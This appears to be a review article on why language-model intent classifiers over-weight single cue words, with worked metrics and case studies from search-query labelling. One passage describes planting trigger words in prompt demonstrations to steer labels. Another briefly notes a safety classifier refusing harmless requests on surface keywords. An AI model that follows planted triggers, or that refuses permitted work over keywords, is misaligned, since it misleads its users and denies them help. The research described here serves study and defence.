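# Over-weighting of single words when language models classify the intent of a query

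## Intent classification and the error of following one word

Intent classification is the task of assigning a user's query to one category from a fixed list, based on what the user wants. The category determines which tool, model or page answers the query. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (Chen, Yang and Hayou, 2026) describes systems built on large language models in which a classifier first identifies the intent, and the system then sends the prompt to a suitable model or tool. The user usually sees only the outcome. If someone types "map out my week" into an assistant for geographic data and gets a map back, the classifier has relied on the word "map" alone.

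Such mistakes can cost more than the automation saves. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) assigned illustrative costs to IT support tickets: 0 if the classifier routes the ticket correctly, 1 if a person sorts it by hand, and 5 if it goes to the wrong queue, because a person must still handle it later and someone must redo the work. If p is the probability that the label is right, the expected cost of automatic routing is no more than the cost of sorting by hand only when 5(1 − p) ≤ 1, or p ≥ 0.8.

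### Intent and topic

The intent of a query is what the user wants done or answered, and its topic is what the query mentions. One user might ask a chatbot to rewrite an email, and another might ask how formal an email to a landlord should be. The topic is the same, but the first user wants a text and the second wants advice. OpenAI's published scheme sorts ChatGPT messages into three intents. The prompt reproduced in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) defines "Asking" as seeking information or advice, "Doing" as giving the chatbot a task to perform, and "Expressing" as doing neither. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied the scheme to 202,590 conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and separately assigned each conversation one of 24 topics.

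Not everyone distinguishes intent from topic. In their main task, Chen and colleagues sort prompts into mathematics, code and general text, and call these categories intents, although they are closer to topics. The difference matters because a single word is much better evidence of topic than of intent. The word "map" almost guarantees that a query has something to do with maps or mapping out, but not that the user wants a map.

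The best-known intent labels come from web search. *A taxonomy of web search* (Broder, 2002) divides queries into three classes. In an informational query, the user wants information they assume is on some page ("Scoville heat units"). In a navigational query, the user wants to reach a particular site ("Greyhound Bus"). In a transactional query, the user wants to do something on the web, and Broder's examples are shopping, downloading a file and finding a map.

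It is often unclear from a query's text which class applies. Yu, Limock and Dietze (2022), in *Still Haven't Found What You're Looking For*, give the example "Elbphilharmonie", the name of a concert venue. Someone who types it might want tickets, the venue's website or information about the place. Broder called inferring intent from a query "at best an inexact science, but usually a wild guess". Estimates of how common each class is support this. Broder judged 48% of 400 queries from the AltaVista search engine to be informational. Jansen, Booth and Spink, in *Determining the informational, navigational, and transactional intent of Web queries*, used software to label more than 1.5 million queries and classed over 80% as informational. The two studies used different logs, but a gap that wide suggests that the boundaries between classes also depend on who draws them. So when a classifier and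 a human labeller disagree, sometimes neither is clearly wrong.

### A language model as the classifier

Older systems followed keywords on purpose. Jansen and colleagues wrote rules that matched particular words, and *ORCAS-I* (Alexander, Kusa and de Vries, 2022) kept "download" and "buy" as signs of a transactional query. Designers sometimes still want this behavior. The public-service assistant in *KumbhDoot* (2026) checks each query against a list of emergency phrases before classifying it, which is sensible when a false alarm does less harm than a missed emergency.

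The simplest way to use a language model instead is to give it a prompt that lists and defines the labels and ask it to return one. The Microsoft 365 Copilot study in *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini the list of intents in its system prompt and had it label each user message twice, first with a broad intent and then with a narrower one. The model also received three other messages from the same conversation, because a message such as "give me 10 more" has no recognisable intent by itself. Some prompts omit the definitions. The customer-support prompt in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) requires exactly one of 27 label names, and Gupta's prompts also gave names without definitions, so the model had to choose a label mostly from the wording of the names and the ticket.

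A prompt can also contain demonstrations, which are worked examples with their labels. The intent prompt in *Self-Guided Function Calling in Large Language Models via Stepwise Experience Recall* (2025) describes eight categories, includes demonstrations, and has the model write out its reasoning before the label.

Fine-tuning changes a model by training it further on labelled queries. Alexander and de Vries (2025), in *In a Few Words*, fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on up to 60,000 search queries with Broder's three labels. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. Their training labels came from the ORCAS-I rules rather than from people, so the model also learned from the rules' mistakes.

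The last method predicts the label from the model's activations, without generating text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) in a prompt. Chen and colleagues averaged the activations from the model's last block over the whole prompt, then trained a small network or a single linear layer (a linear probe) to predict the label from that average. This adds very little computation to what the model already does.

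Comparisons between fine-tuned and prompted classifiers depend heavily on the data each one learns from. On the same 1,000 tickets, Gupta measured 87.9% accuracy for DistilBERT, a small model fine-tuned on 33,486 labelled tickets, and 47.7% for the best prompted model, Claude Haiku 4.5 with 24 demonstrations. Chen and colleagues found the reverse on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems unlike those in the training data. Qwen3-8B, prompted directly, labelled 99.6% of them correctly, compared with 42.3% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, another small model.

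### An assistant for geographic data

An imaginary assistant sorts queries under four labels. "Map request" means that the user wants to see where something is, "data request" that the user wants records or a file, and "explanation" that the user wants something explained in words, including how the assistant itself works. "Other" covers everything else. The table shows how a deliberately crude classifier labels eight invented queries. It returns "map request" if the query contains "map", "data request" if it contains "data", "explanation" if it contains "explain", and "other" if it contains none of these words.

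| Invented query | Correct label | Label from the word |
|---|---|---|
| show me a map of bus stops in York | map request | map request |
| where are the flood zones near Leeds | map request | other |
| map out my week | other | map request |
| download the census data for Kent | data request | data request |
| give me every borehole record in Cornwall as a spreadsheet | data request | other |
| what data does this app keep about me | explanation | data request |
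| why does Greenland look so big on this map | explanation | map request |
| explain what a contour line is | explanation | explanation |

A language model is unlikely to be as crude as this, but real assistants face the same choices. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Barrier-free GeoQA Portal*, built an assistant for geographic data in which GPT-4o sends each query either to an "Analyzer", for new searches and calculations, or to an "Explainer", for questions about earlier results and the data the system holds. One of the two demonstrations in the routing prompt sends "I want to know what data I have" to the Explainer. That demonstration covers the confusion, whether or not the designers had it in mind.

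### What counts as over-weighting

A cue word, such as "map" or "data", is one that people associate with a particular label or that correlates with it statistically. Cue words are legitimate evidence. If 80 of every 100 queries containing "map" are map requests, a classifier with no other information should answer "map request" and will be right 80 times. The error occurs when the rest of the query shows that it is one of the other 20 and the classifier still answers "map request". *Competency Problems* (2021) grants that "amazing" can genuinely correlate with positive film reviews, but argues that such correlations still lead models to overweight simple features. Its theoretical starting point is that no single word should carry any information about the label in a language-understanding problem. That is too strict for intents, since people who want maps do tend to write "map".

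An exact definition needs two queries. Let f(q) be the label that the classifier returns for a query q, and y(q) the correct label. Take q and q′ that differ in a cue word, which one contains and the other lacks. The classifier over-weights the word on this pair if

y(q) = y(q′) but f(q) ≠ f(q′).

If changing one word in a query changes the label but not the intent, at least one of the two labels is wrong. This is a narrower version of the test in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), which a predictor passes if its prediction stays the same whenever an irrelevant part of the input changes. The word "map" is irrelevant in some queries but decisive in others, such as "show me a map of bus stops in York", where the label ought to change if "map" becomes "list". The test therefore applies only to edits that preserve the intent, and a person has to judge which edits do.

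A classifier that follows one word can produce false positives, as when it labels "plan out my week" as "other" but "map out my week" as "map request". It can also miss queries that have the intent but lack the word. It mislabels "Where are the flood zones near Leeds", but would have labelled it correctly if it had begun "show me on a map". These misses are easy to overlook because the query contains no odd word to notice. Ilyankou, Cavazzi and Haworth (2026), in *Much of Geospatial Web Search Is Beyond Traditional GIS*, searched 1.01 million Bing queries for those that need geographic knowledge to answer, without first filtering by place names or spatial keywords. Queries about costs and prices made up 15.3% of those they found, and a list of geographic words would easily miss them.

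A classifier can over-weight a word and still return the correct label, and a wrong label can have other causes. The crude classifier labels "show me a map of bus stops in York" correctly and, for the same reason, mislabels "show me where the bus stops are in York". Gupta reports a "surface-keyword bias" in prompted models and gives the example of the ticket "weekend access and for the event", which belonged to Hardware but which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct sent to Access. The most obvious explanation is the word "access", but the accompanying count of 58 Hardware tickets sent to Access includes every ticket with that confusion, whatever its cause. Gupta's other example, "visual studio professional license", which Llama-3-8B sent to Hardware, contains no obvious hardware word. Establishing the cause requires minimal pairs, which are queries that differ by one small edit.

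Chen and colleagues changed the wording of problems while keeping the correct label fixed. They had GPT-4o rewrite the MATH500 problems to look like coding tasks, though human readers could still recognise the mathematics. A small network trained on the activations of Qwen3-32B labelled 86.9% of the original problems correctly, but only 11.7% of the mildest rewrites, which changed mainly the vocabulary. GPT-5, prompted directly, labelled 98% of those rewrites correctly. The experiment shows how much vocabulary can affect a classifier, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one word because the rewriting changed many words at once. The labels are also closer to topics than to intents.

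### Counting the errors

To measure the error on a set of queries with correct labels from people, take one label at a time. A true positive (TP) is a query that has the label and gets it. A false positive (FP) gets the label without having it, and a false negative (FN) has the label without getting it. Then:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

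Precision is the share of the queries given a label that truly belong to it, and recall is the share of the queries belonging to a label that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low. The eight invented queries give these values:

| Label | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| map request | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
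| data request | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| explanation | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| other | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every wrong label is a false positive for the label given and a false negative for the correct one. "Explanation" has perfect precision because its own cue word caused no errors, but poor recall because the words "map" and "data" led the model to give two of its three queries other labels. An auditor who looked only at the "explanation" row would look for the cause in the wrong place.

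Recall is also harder to measure, because the misses are among queries that nobody had reason to inspect. Ilyankou and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 five times on each of 5,000 queries, and 628 received at least one "geospatial" vote. They manually confirmed 561 of these, a precision of 0.89. They also checked a random sample of 572 of the 4,372 queries without a vote and found seven that the model had missed. Counting only those seven gives a recall of 561/568, or 0.99. But at the same rate, the model probably missed about 53 of the 4,372, which would put recall at about 0.91. The confidence interval is wide because this estimate is based on only seven misses.

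Recall can rise while precision falls, so recall alone can make a worse prompt look better. Alexander and de Vries started from a prompt with definitions and typical keywords for each of Broder's labels, and added five demonstrations per label. For LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct, recall averaged over the three labels rose from 0.703 to 0.737, but average precision fell from 0.692 to 0.605 and average F1 fell from 0.693 to 0.631.

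## How one word comes to decide the label

Language models can use more than keywords to classify text. In *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026), a keyword list marked 547 sentences as highly certain because they contained words such as "always" or "clearly". The language model doubao-seed-2.0-lite labelled 223 of them (41%) as hedged or neutral. One contained the phrase "never absolutely totally confident", where "never" reverses the meaning of the rest. The test texts in *Whether, Not Which* (2026) had almost no emotion words to match, but probes trained on language models' activations still distinguished the emotions, with scores of 0.93 to 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

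A model may have the information it needs to classify a query correctly and still return the label that one word suggests. Training data, demonstrations in the prompt, or the names and definitions of the labels can give that word too much weight. A short query may also contain little other evidence of intent.

### Correlation in the training data

A fine-tuned classifier learns from whatever separates the labels in its training data, including single words. *Competency Problems* treats all correlations between single words and labels as spurious in language-understanding tasks, because even "amazing" can appear in a negative review, for example through negation or sarcasm. If, as the paper assumes, no single word should favour a label, any such correlation in the training data comes from how people wrote or selected the examples.

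The paper models that selection as a filter. Suppose there are two labels, and texts containing a certain word are evenly split between them. Whoever collects the data discards a text that has the word and the second label with probability r. Among the remaining texts with the word, the share with the first label is then

1 / (2 − r).

If r is 0.75, the share is 0.8. Collecting more texts in the same way makes the estimate of 0.8 more precise but doesn't bring the share back to 0.5. Something similar could happen to an assistant for geographic data whose early users came mainly to look at maps. Its logs would contain few queries like "map out my week", no matter how long the team collected data.

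To find the affected words, the paper uses a z-statistic, which measures how far a word's association with a label exceeds what chance would produce:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs in the training data, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share to expect if the word carried no information. Suppose "map" occurs in 100 training queries, 80 of them labelled "map request", and there are four equally likely labels. Then p̂ is 0.80, p₀ is 0.25, and

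z = (0.80 − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 12.7.

With 400 such queries and the same share, z would be twice as large. Because z grows with n, it can also be high for common words that lean only slightly toward a label. A word that occurs in 10,000 queries, 28% of them map requests, has a z of about 6.9. *Competency Problems* found many words like this in SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Few people would have suspected "there", which had the strongest association with the label "entailment", or "for" and "to", which had the strongest with "neutral".

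Intent labels are rarely equally common, so p₀ should be the label's share of the training data. If 60% of all training queries were map requests, the same 80 out of 100 would give a z of only 4.1. A cue word can also be legitimate evidence, so a high z is only a reason to check how the classifier handles the exceptions, such as the other 20 queries containing "map".

The statistic describes the data, so the paper also tested whether models had learned the correlations. It gave fine-tuned models a single word as one of the two sentences and left the other blank. For each label, it compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. In ALBERT, a small model fine-tuned on SNLI, the average probability of the label was higher with the high-z words than with the low-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for "entailment", 12.5 for "contradiction" and 7.9 for "neutral". The difference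 for "entailment" was only 2.2 points in a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI. The paper notes that one-word inputs are very unnatural, and a word may have less influence in a full sentence.

A newer model shows the same weakness when a correlation is planted in its training data. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on reviews in which mentions of ambiance correlated with higher ratings, then tested it on reviews where the correlation was reversed. The model was less accurate than one trained without the correlation. The training prompts also tagged the ambiance concept, which made the pattern easier to learn.

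*Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (2023) found shortcuts in which the cue was a concept, which a writer can express in many different words. These shortcuts appeared both in fine-tuned models and in models that learned from demonstrations. An intent classifier could likewise learn that any mention of a place means "map request". Deleting the word "map" from a query would then not remove the shortcut.

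These experiments establish the effect for models fine-tuned on inference and sentiment, but none tested intent classification. For a model that is prompted rather than fine-tuned, the corresponding explanation is that its pretraining text strongly associates "map" with wanting to see a map. This is plausible but much harder to check, because there is no labelled dataset from which to compute p̂ and n.

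### Demonstrations in the prompt

A prompt can create a shortcut without any training. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, showed this by choosing a target label and adding the same trigger to the end of every demonstration with that label. They then added the trigger to test texts that had a different label. A model that relied on the trigger instead of the text's meaning should wrongly return the target label. The trigger was either a common word (given as "water" in one place in the paper and "movie" in another) or the sentence "This is a shortcut."

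The models classified film reviews (SST2 and MR) and product reviews (CR) as positive or negative, and social media posts (OLID) as offensive or not. Each prompt had four demonstrations. With the word as the trigger, GPT2-large's accuracy on MR fell from 63.5% to 22.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Meta's OPT models lost less accuracy. The table gives their losses from the word trigger in percentage points.

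| Model | SST2 | MR | CR | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 5.8 | 16.2 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.8 | 13.7 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| OPT-6.7B | 8.5 | 12.5 | 5.4 | 11.2 |
| OPT-13B | 20.6 | 15.6 | 24.4 | 15.2 |

The sentence lowered accuracy more, by between 17 and 59 points for the OPT models. Tang and colleagues also tried adding the trigger only to the demonstrations, which mostly changed accuracy by less than five points, and only to the test texts, which changed it by less than four. The large losses therefore came from the pairing of trigger and label.

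The paper concludes that larger models rely more on shortcuts. The biggest OPT model lost the most on three of the four datasets, but OPT-2.7B lost less than OPT-1.3B on all four, so the trend depends heavily on one model. A single demonstration with the trigger, out of eight, was enough to cause a large drop, which is a more useful result for anyone writing an intent prompt. A prompt in which "map" appears in one "map request" demonstration and nowhere else has the same structure. Unlike the trigger, though, "map" is real evidence of the intent, so the demonstration would strengthen an association the model already has.

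GPT-2 and OPT are long out of date, and later work tests newer models less directly. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro on inference datasets designed to expose shortcuts. GPT-4 is much stronger than GPT-2 or OPT, but it still did poorly on some of the datasets. Its accuracy ranged from 54% to 100% without demonstrations, and adding three randomly chosen demonstrations didn't fix this (50% to 99%).

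The choice of demonstration texts matters even when their labels are balanced. In an example from *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* (2024), a model labelled a news article "business" with one set of demonstrations and "sports" with another, although both sets had the same labels in the same order. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), Qiu, Peng and colleagues altered the texts of demonstrations while keeping their labels correct, and found that accuracy could still fall substantially on sentiment, logic and mathematics tasks, especially with smaller models and harder tasks.

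In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) tested six models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with up to 8 billion parameters, on simple choices such as whether "barks, fetches sticks" describes a dog or a cat. When all eight demonstrations in the prompt had the label "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was 12% or less in every model. Qwen3-8B scored 86% with balanced demonstrations, 42% when seven of the eight were labelled "cat", and 0% when all eight were.

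Liu also found that the correct answer could be read from the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B almost every time, but later layers overrode it. The cause was the repeated label rather than a word in the text to be classified. Liu argues that the effect goes beyond the "context" type of label bias described by Fei and colleagues (2023), partly because standard corrections to the label probabilities still left a gap of 40 percentage points.

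Liu's six models were not instruction-tuned. Instruction-tuned models failed in the same way when Liu gave them plain text, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost only 18 points when the prompt used its chat format. The benefit of using the chat format varied between model families. People are also unlikely to design an intent prompt whose demonstrations all have the same label, but software that chooses the demonstrations can come close to this by accident.

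Many systems choose demonstrations automatically, by retrieving the labelled examples most similar to the new text. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, studied this on three sets of political texts, with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B. Retrieval raised Mistral-7B's F1 on reports of political violence in Pakistan from 0.55 to 0.77, but a simple vote among the labels of the retrieved examples, without a language model, accounted for 93% of that gain. When the researchers swapped two or more labels in the demonstrations and left the definitions correct, Mistral-7B's F1 fell to 0.46. The same swap lowered the F1 of the larger Llama-3.3-70B from 0.81 to 0.43. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) also found that GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B mostly returned the label that such a vote would give, even when the retrieved labels were mixed.

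This suggests how retrieval could cause over-weighting. If the examples retrieved for "map out my week" share the word "map", most will be map requests, and the model will tend to follow their labels. Whether that happens depends on the retrieval method. Mishra and colleagues compared texts by overall meaning, and a good method of that kind might find "plan my week" instead. None of these studies tested whether a shared word leads to a wrong intent, so for current intent classifiers this remains an inference.

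*Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a loosely related example from a simulated grammar course in which Qwen-2.5-7B played four students. A new question closely resembled an old one whose answer was "broken", but the correct answer was now "breaking". Three of the four students, including the one with no assigned personality, answered "broken".

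### Names and definitions of the labels

A label's name is itself a cue, since a query containing "map" matches the name "Map request" whatever the user wants. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, found a case of this in news reports about protests. Mistral-7B labelled a report RALLY when its first sentence contained the word "rally", although the event clearly fitted the definition of DEMONSTRATION. They attributed the error to the shared word after reading the report and the model's output, but did not remove the word to see whether the label changed.

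Their other tests show more generally that label names influence the result. On the reports of violence in Pakistan, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did worse when the researchers replaced meaningful names with generic ones such as LABEL_1, or attached the names to the wrong definitions. Neither change would have affected a model that relied only on the definitions. The models also had trouble with exclusion rules. In one test, the researchers added a note that a category did not apply to any document that discussed an elephant, and a sentence about elephants to the document. Both models often failed to respond correctly across the test's four combinations of original and edited text. Separately, Mistral-7B assigned a welfare label to a sentence about education funding, even though the label's definition explicitly excluded education.

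Mishra and colleagues measured the conflict between label names and definitions more directly. They moved each definition, unchanged, to a different label, then counted how often the model's answers matched the new pairing and how often they matched the old one. On the protest reports, Mistral-7B matched the old pairing 56% of the time and the new one 11%. For sentences from party manifestos, the figures were 30% and 3%. In a smaller test on 200 manifesto sentences, Llama-3.3-70B did no better, matching the old pairing for half of them and the new one for none.

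Fine-tuning raised two models' agreement with the old definitions by 5 to 29 points across three datasets, while their agreement with the new definitions barely rose or fell. The fine-tuned models were also more accurate under the normal definitions, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the problem.

This is strong evidence that a name can outweigh a definition, but weaker evidence that a shared word is responsible. A model that ignores the definitions could still choose the name that best fits the meaning of the text. The RALLY case bears more directly on shared words, as do errors that reviewers found when language models screened research abstracts. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) lists "keyword overweight" as a separate error type. In one case, a model accepted a study of type 1 diabetes that was clearly outside the review's scope, because the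 abstract mentioned open-source software for delivering insulin. In another, it accepted a study of hardware testing, which the criteria explicitly excluded. The paper found no clear case in which this error made a model reject a relevant study.

*Beyond Keywords* (2025) found that language models looking for ableist statements about autism often flagged a sentence because of a particular term, and often missed harmful stereotypes that contained no obviously negative word. In both papers, the cause is an inference from reading the errors, as it is in Halterman and Keith's work.

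Models don't always disregard definitions, though. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, attached definitions to the wrong labels for GPT-4, LLaMA-3, Phi-3 and Mistral-7B. They scored the results with a correlation measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4's score fell only from 0.83 to 0.74 on natural language inference, but it halved from 0.35 to 0.17 on sorting posts about mental health. They attribute this to models relying more on what they already know in general tasks and more on supplied definitions in specialised ones. If so, definitions should matter most when the intent categories are specific to one product, and models may rely less on the definition of a label that seems self-explanatory, like "map request".

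A definition that the model does follow can also cause the error. ReSearch, a search system for Earth science data, divides queries into two intents. Sun, Wen and Yang (2026) published its full prompt in *ReSearch*. Type A means that the user knows what data they want, and Type B means that the user has a research goal but doesn't know which data they need. These are proper definitions of intent, but the prompt then explains each type by what users "mention". For Type A, it lists variables such as precipitation and temperature, satellites, dataset names, and data formats or sources. For Type B, it lists research topics, problems to solve, and "general questions without specific data mentions". The examples reinforce this by classifying queries as Type A because they mention a variable, a platform or a dataset.

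The invented query "why is precipitation falling in the Sahel" is a research question that names no dataset, which points to Type B. But precipitation is on the list of variables for Type A, so a model that answers "A" is partly following instructions. ReSearch only corrects the spelling of Type A queries, while for Type B a language model rewrites the query to name the data that the research would need. If the classifier chose Type A here, the system would skip a rewrite that could have helped the user.

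Sun and colleagues report no accuracy for the intent step. They do report that the top 100 results included, on average, 38% of the relevant datasets for 14 keyword queries and 29% for 28 queries that described a research goal. Those figures reflect the whole system, and many things other than a wrong intent could lower them. The test queries would also have made the intent step look easy, because the keyword queries were lists of technical terms and the others were sentences beginning "I want to", so form alone separated them. A query that states a goal and also names a variable would be a harder test.

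*Automatic Labelling with Open-source LLMs using Dynamic Label Schema Integration* (2025) instead pairs each short label name with a description of about 50 words, and suggests that descriptions of intents could cover the user's actions or objectives. A description like that at least doesn't direct the model to look for particular words.

### Short queries

In a three-word search query, one word is a large part of the evidence. A simple calculation shows the effect by treating every word as a separate clue, as the older classifiers known as naive Bayes do. It starts from the odds that any query is a map request. Each word then multiplies the odds by a ratio, which is how much more often the word occurs in map requests than in other queries. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum:

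log-odds after reading = log-odds before reading + Σ log [P(word | map request) / P(word | any other label)]

In the training data imagined earlier, a quarter of all queries were map requests, so the odds of a map request start at 1 to 3. Among queries containing "map", the odds were 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, so the word multiplies the odds by 12. Suppose "week", "essay" and "deadlines" are each half as common in map requests as in other queries, and the remaining words are neutral.

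| Evidence | "map my week" | "map my week around two essay deadlines" |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before reading (1 to 3) | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| "map" (× 12) | +2.48 | +2.48 |
| "week" (× ½) | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| "essay" (× ½) | none | −0.69 |
| "deadlines" (× ½) | none | −0.69 |
| Sum | +0.69 | −0.69 |
| Probability of a map request | 67% | 33% |

The user wants the same kind of help in both cases, but only the longer query contains enough other evidence to outweigh "map". The ratio of 12 is correct as an average over all queries, but the classifier still over-weights the word in the short query, because it would give "plan my week" a different label. The meaning is obvious to a person because the thing to be mapped is a week, but treating words separately loses that combination.

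Extra words help less if the classifier gives "map" more weight than the data supports. If the word's contribution were 50% larger, at +3.73, the classifier would label even the longer query a map request, with a probability of 63%.

Language models don't add up separate scores for words, and they can use combinations such as "never absolutely totally confident". The calculation therefore gives a reason to expect short queries to be riskier, but doesn't establish that they are. Testing that would require varying the length of queries while keeping the intent fixed, which none of the studies above did. Long texts are also at risk, since the protest reports in which Mistral-7B chose RALLY typically ran to more than 400 words.

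Short queries are also more often ambiguous, which is a separate problem from over-weighting. Someone who types "Kent census map data" could want to see a map or to get the file behind it. The text doesn't settle which, so a classifier that picks either label hasn't necessarily over-weighted a word. "Map my week" is also short, but most people would read it the same way. An auditor can check for ambiguity by having several people label the query independently. If they split between two labels, the query is probably ambiguous. If they agree with each other but not with the classifier, over-weighting is a possible explanation.

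A language model may be a poor substitute for those people. Alexander and de Vries cite a study in which GPT-4, now an old model, resolved ambiguity correctly only 30% of the time.

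## Documented cases in search and query labelling

The studies in this section give only indirect evidence that intent classifiers over-weight single words, because none of them tests an intent classifier on minimal pairs. Some compare a classifier's intent labels with people's labels but don't vary the wording of the queries, so they can count errors but can't establish the cause. Others establish a cause by inserting words into a text and recording how the label changes, but the models they test judge whether a search result answers a query, not what the query's intent is.

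### Intent labels for Bing queries

Alexander and de Vries compared two Llama models from 2024 with the keyword-based ORCAS-I rules on 1,000 Bing queries. Two search specialists had labelled 786 of the queries informational, 171 navigational and 43 transactional. The simplest prompt only defined the three labels. The next one added typical keywords, such as "download" and "buy" for transactional queries and "login" and "site" for navigational ones. A third prompt added five examples of each label, and the "clue-and-reasoning" prompt also explained why each example had its label. The table gives averages over the three labels.

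| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCAS-I rules | 0.865 | 0.701 | 0.743 |
| Llama 8B, definitions | 0.378 | 0.379 | 0.377 |
| Llama 8B, definitions and keywords | 0.467 | 0.443 | 0.453 |
| Llama 8B, with demonstrations as well | 0.573 | 0.584 | 0.577 |
| Llama 8B, clue-and-reasoning | 0.545 | 0.530 | 0.529 |
| Llama 70B, definitions | 0.682 | 0.577 | 0.610 |
| Llama 70B, definitions and keywords | 0.692 | 0.703 | 0.693 |
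| Llama 70B, with demonstrations as well | 0.605 | 0.737 | 0.631 |
| Llama 70B, clue-and-reasoning | 0.676 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on 60,000 random queries | 0.730 | 0.812 | 0.757 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on 45,000 random and 15,000 high-confidence queries | 0.743 | 0.813 | 0.769 |

With keywords in the prompt, the 70B model matched the rules' recall, and the fine-tuned models exceeded it. None of the Llama models came close to the rules' precision.

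Low precision here does not show that single words caused the errors. Alexander and de Vries did not sort the errors by cause, and the most precise classifier was designed to follow keywords. Adding keywords to the prompt also raised the 70B model's recall from 0.577 to 0.703 and its precision by a point. If the model tended to over-weight words like "download", naming them in the prompt should have produced more false positives. However, these figures are averages over three labels, so precision could still have fallen for one of them.

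The small number of transactional queries could also explain the gap. Suppose a classifier finds all 43 of them but also gives that label to 43 of the other 957 queries. Precision for the label is then 0.5 instead of 1, which lowers the average over the three labels by 0.17, about the difference between the rules and the best prompted model. Another possible explanation is that the specialists, when unsure about a query, looked at the page the user had clicked on, which the models could not see.

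Another problem is that Alexander and de Vries trained the fine-tuned models on equal numbers of queries with each label, although only about 4% of real queries are transactional. A model trained this way greatly overestimates how common transactional queries are, which tends to raise recall for the rare labels and lower precision. Alexander and colleagues had earlier trained BERT, a much smaller and older model, on a random sample of 2 million queries labelled by the rules. BERT reached a precision of 0.821 and a recall of 0.785 on the same 1,000 test queries, using only the query text. Alexander and de Vries suggest that language models are built to give broad, associative responses, but BERT's result makes the training sample at least as likely an explanation.

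The clue-and-reasoning prompt could encourage over-weighting because it asks the model to first collect clues such as keywords. Its explanation for "When was John Lennon born?" starts from the word "when" and the request for a birth date. Compared with plain demonstrations, these explanations raised the 70B model's precision from 0.605 to 0.676 but lowered the 8B model's from 0.573 to 0.545. For both models, a simpler prompt gave a higher F1. Alexander and de Vries think the reasoning can introduce false intermediate steps, but they did not measure how often a false step began with a single word.

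Jansen and colleagues treated the file extensions "zip" and "jpeg" as signs of a transactional query. When Alexander and colleagues examined real queries for the ORCAS-I rules, they found that "zip" usually appeared in "zip code", where the user wants a fact, and that many queries with "jpeg" were about how to convert a file. They removed both words from the transactional rules and made "zip" a sign of a factual query. They also removed "lyrics" and "recipes", because many queries about songs and recipes were factual.

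Like "map", "zip" can name something the user wants or belong to a phrase with a different meaning. The new rule can also fail, since "open a zip file" contains the word but isn't a request for a fact. ORCAS-I reduces this risk by taking a majority vote among its rules, so other features of the query can outvote one word. Single words clearly point to the wrong intent in these cases, but the rules were handwritten, so the cases don't show that a language model would make the same mistakes.

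### Individual errors by intent classifiers

Published examples of language models misclassifying an intent do not all show over-weighting of a single word. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) describes errors on a benchmark with 60 intents. The expected intent for the request "remind me about my schedule for the afternoon" was to set a reminder, but the model labelled it as a request to check the calendar. Following the word "remind" would have produced the expected label. It is also debatable whether the model was wrong, and the paper presents the case as an example of ambiguity.

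Another of its examples looks more like over-weighting. A German speaker asked about their screen's current brightness setting, and the model chose the label for smart-home devices because the question involved the state of a device. The paper says that the model correctly identified "device-related surface features" but chose the wrong category. It also attributes the error to the fine distinctions between the labels, and it did not test whether removing the device-related features would change the model's choice.

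*Paved with True Intents* (2026) found that a safety classifier could state the user's goal correctly and still label the request based on surface keywords, which can lead to the refusal of a harmless request. A sensible explanation of the intent therefore doesn't guarantee that the model used it to choose the label.

In *MindTrellis* (2026), two researchers checked how GPT-4o had classified 152 inputs to a tool for building a map of connected ideas. The model had labelled each input as a request to retrieve information, change the map or elaborate on an existing idea. It made 13 errors, nine of which confused retrieving with elaborating. The paper attributes these nine to overlap in meaning, since both intents involve finding information and differ mainly in whether the tool should add new ideas to the map. Most of the 13 errors were therefore probably not caused by over-weighting a single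 word.

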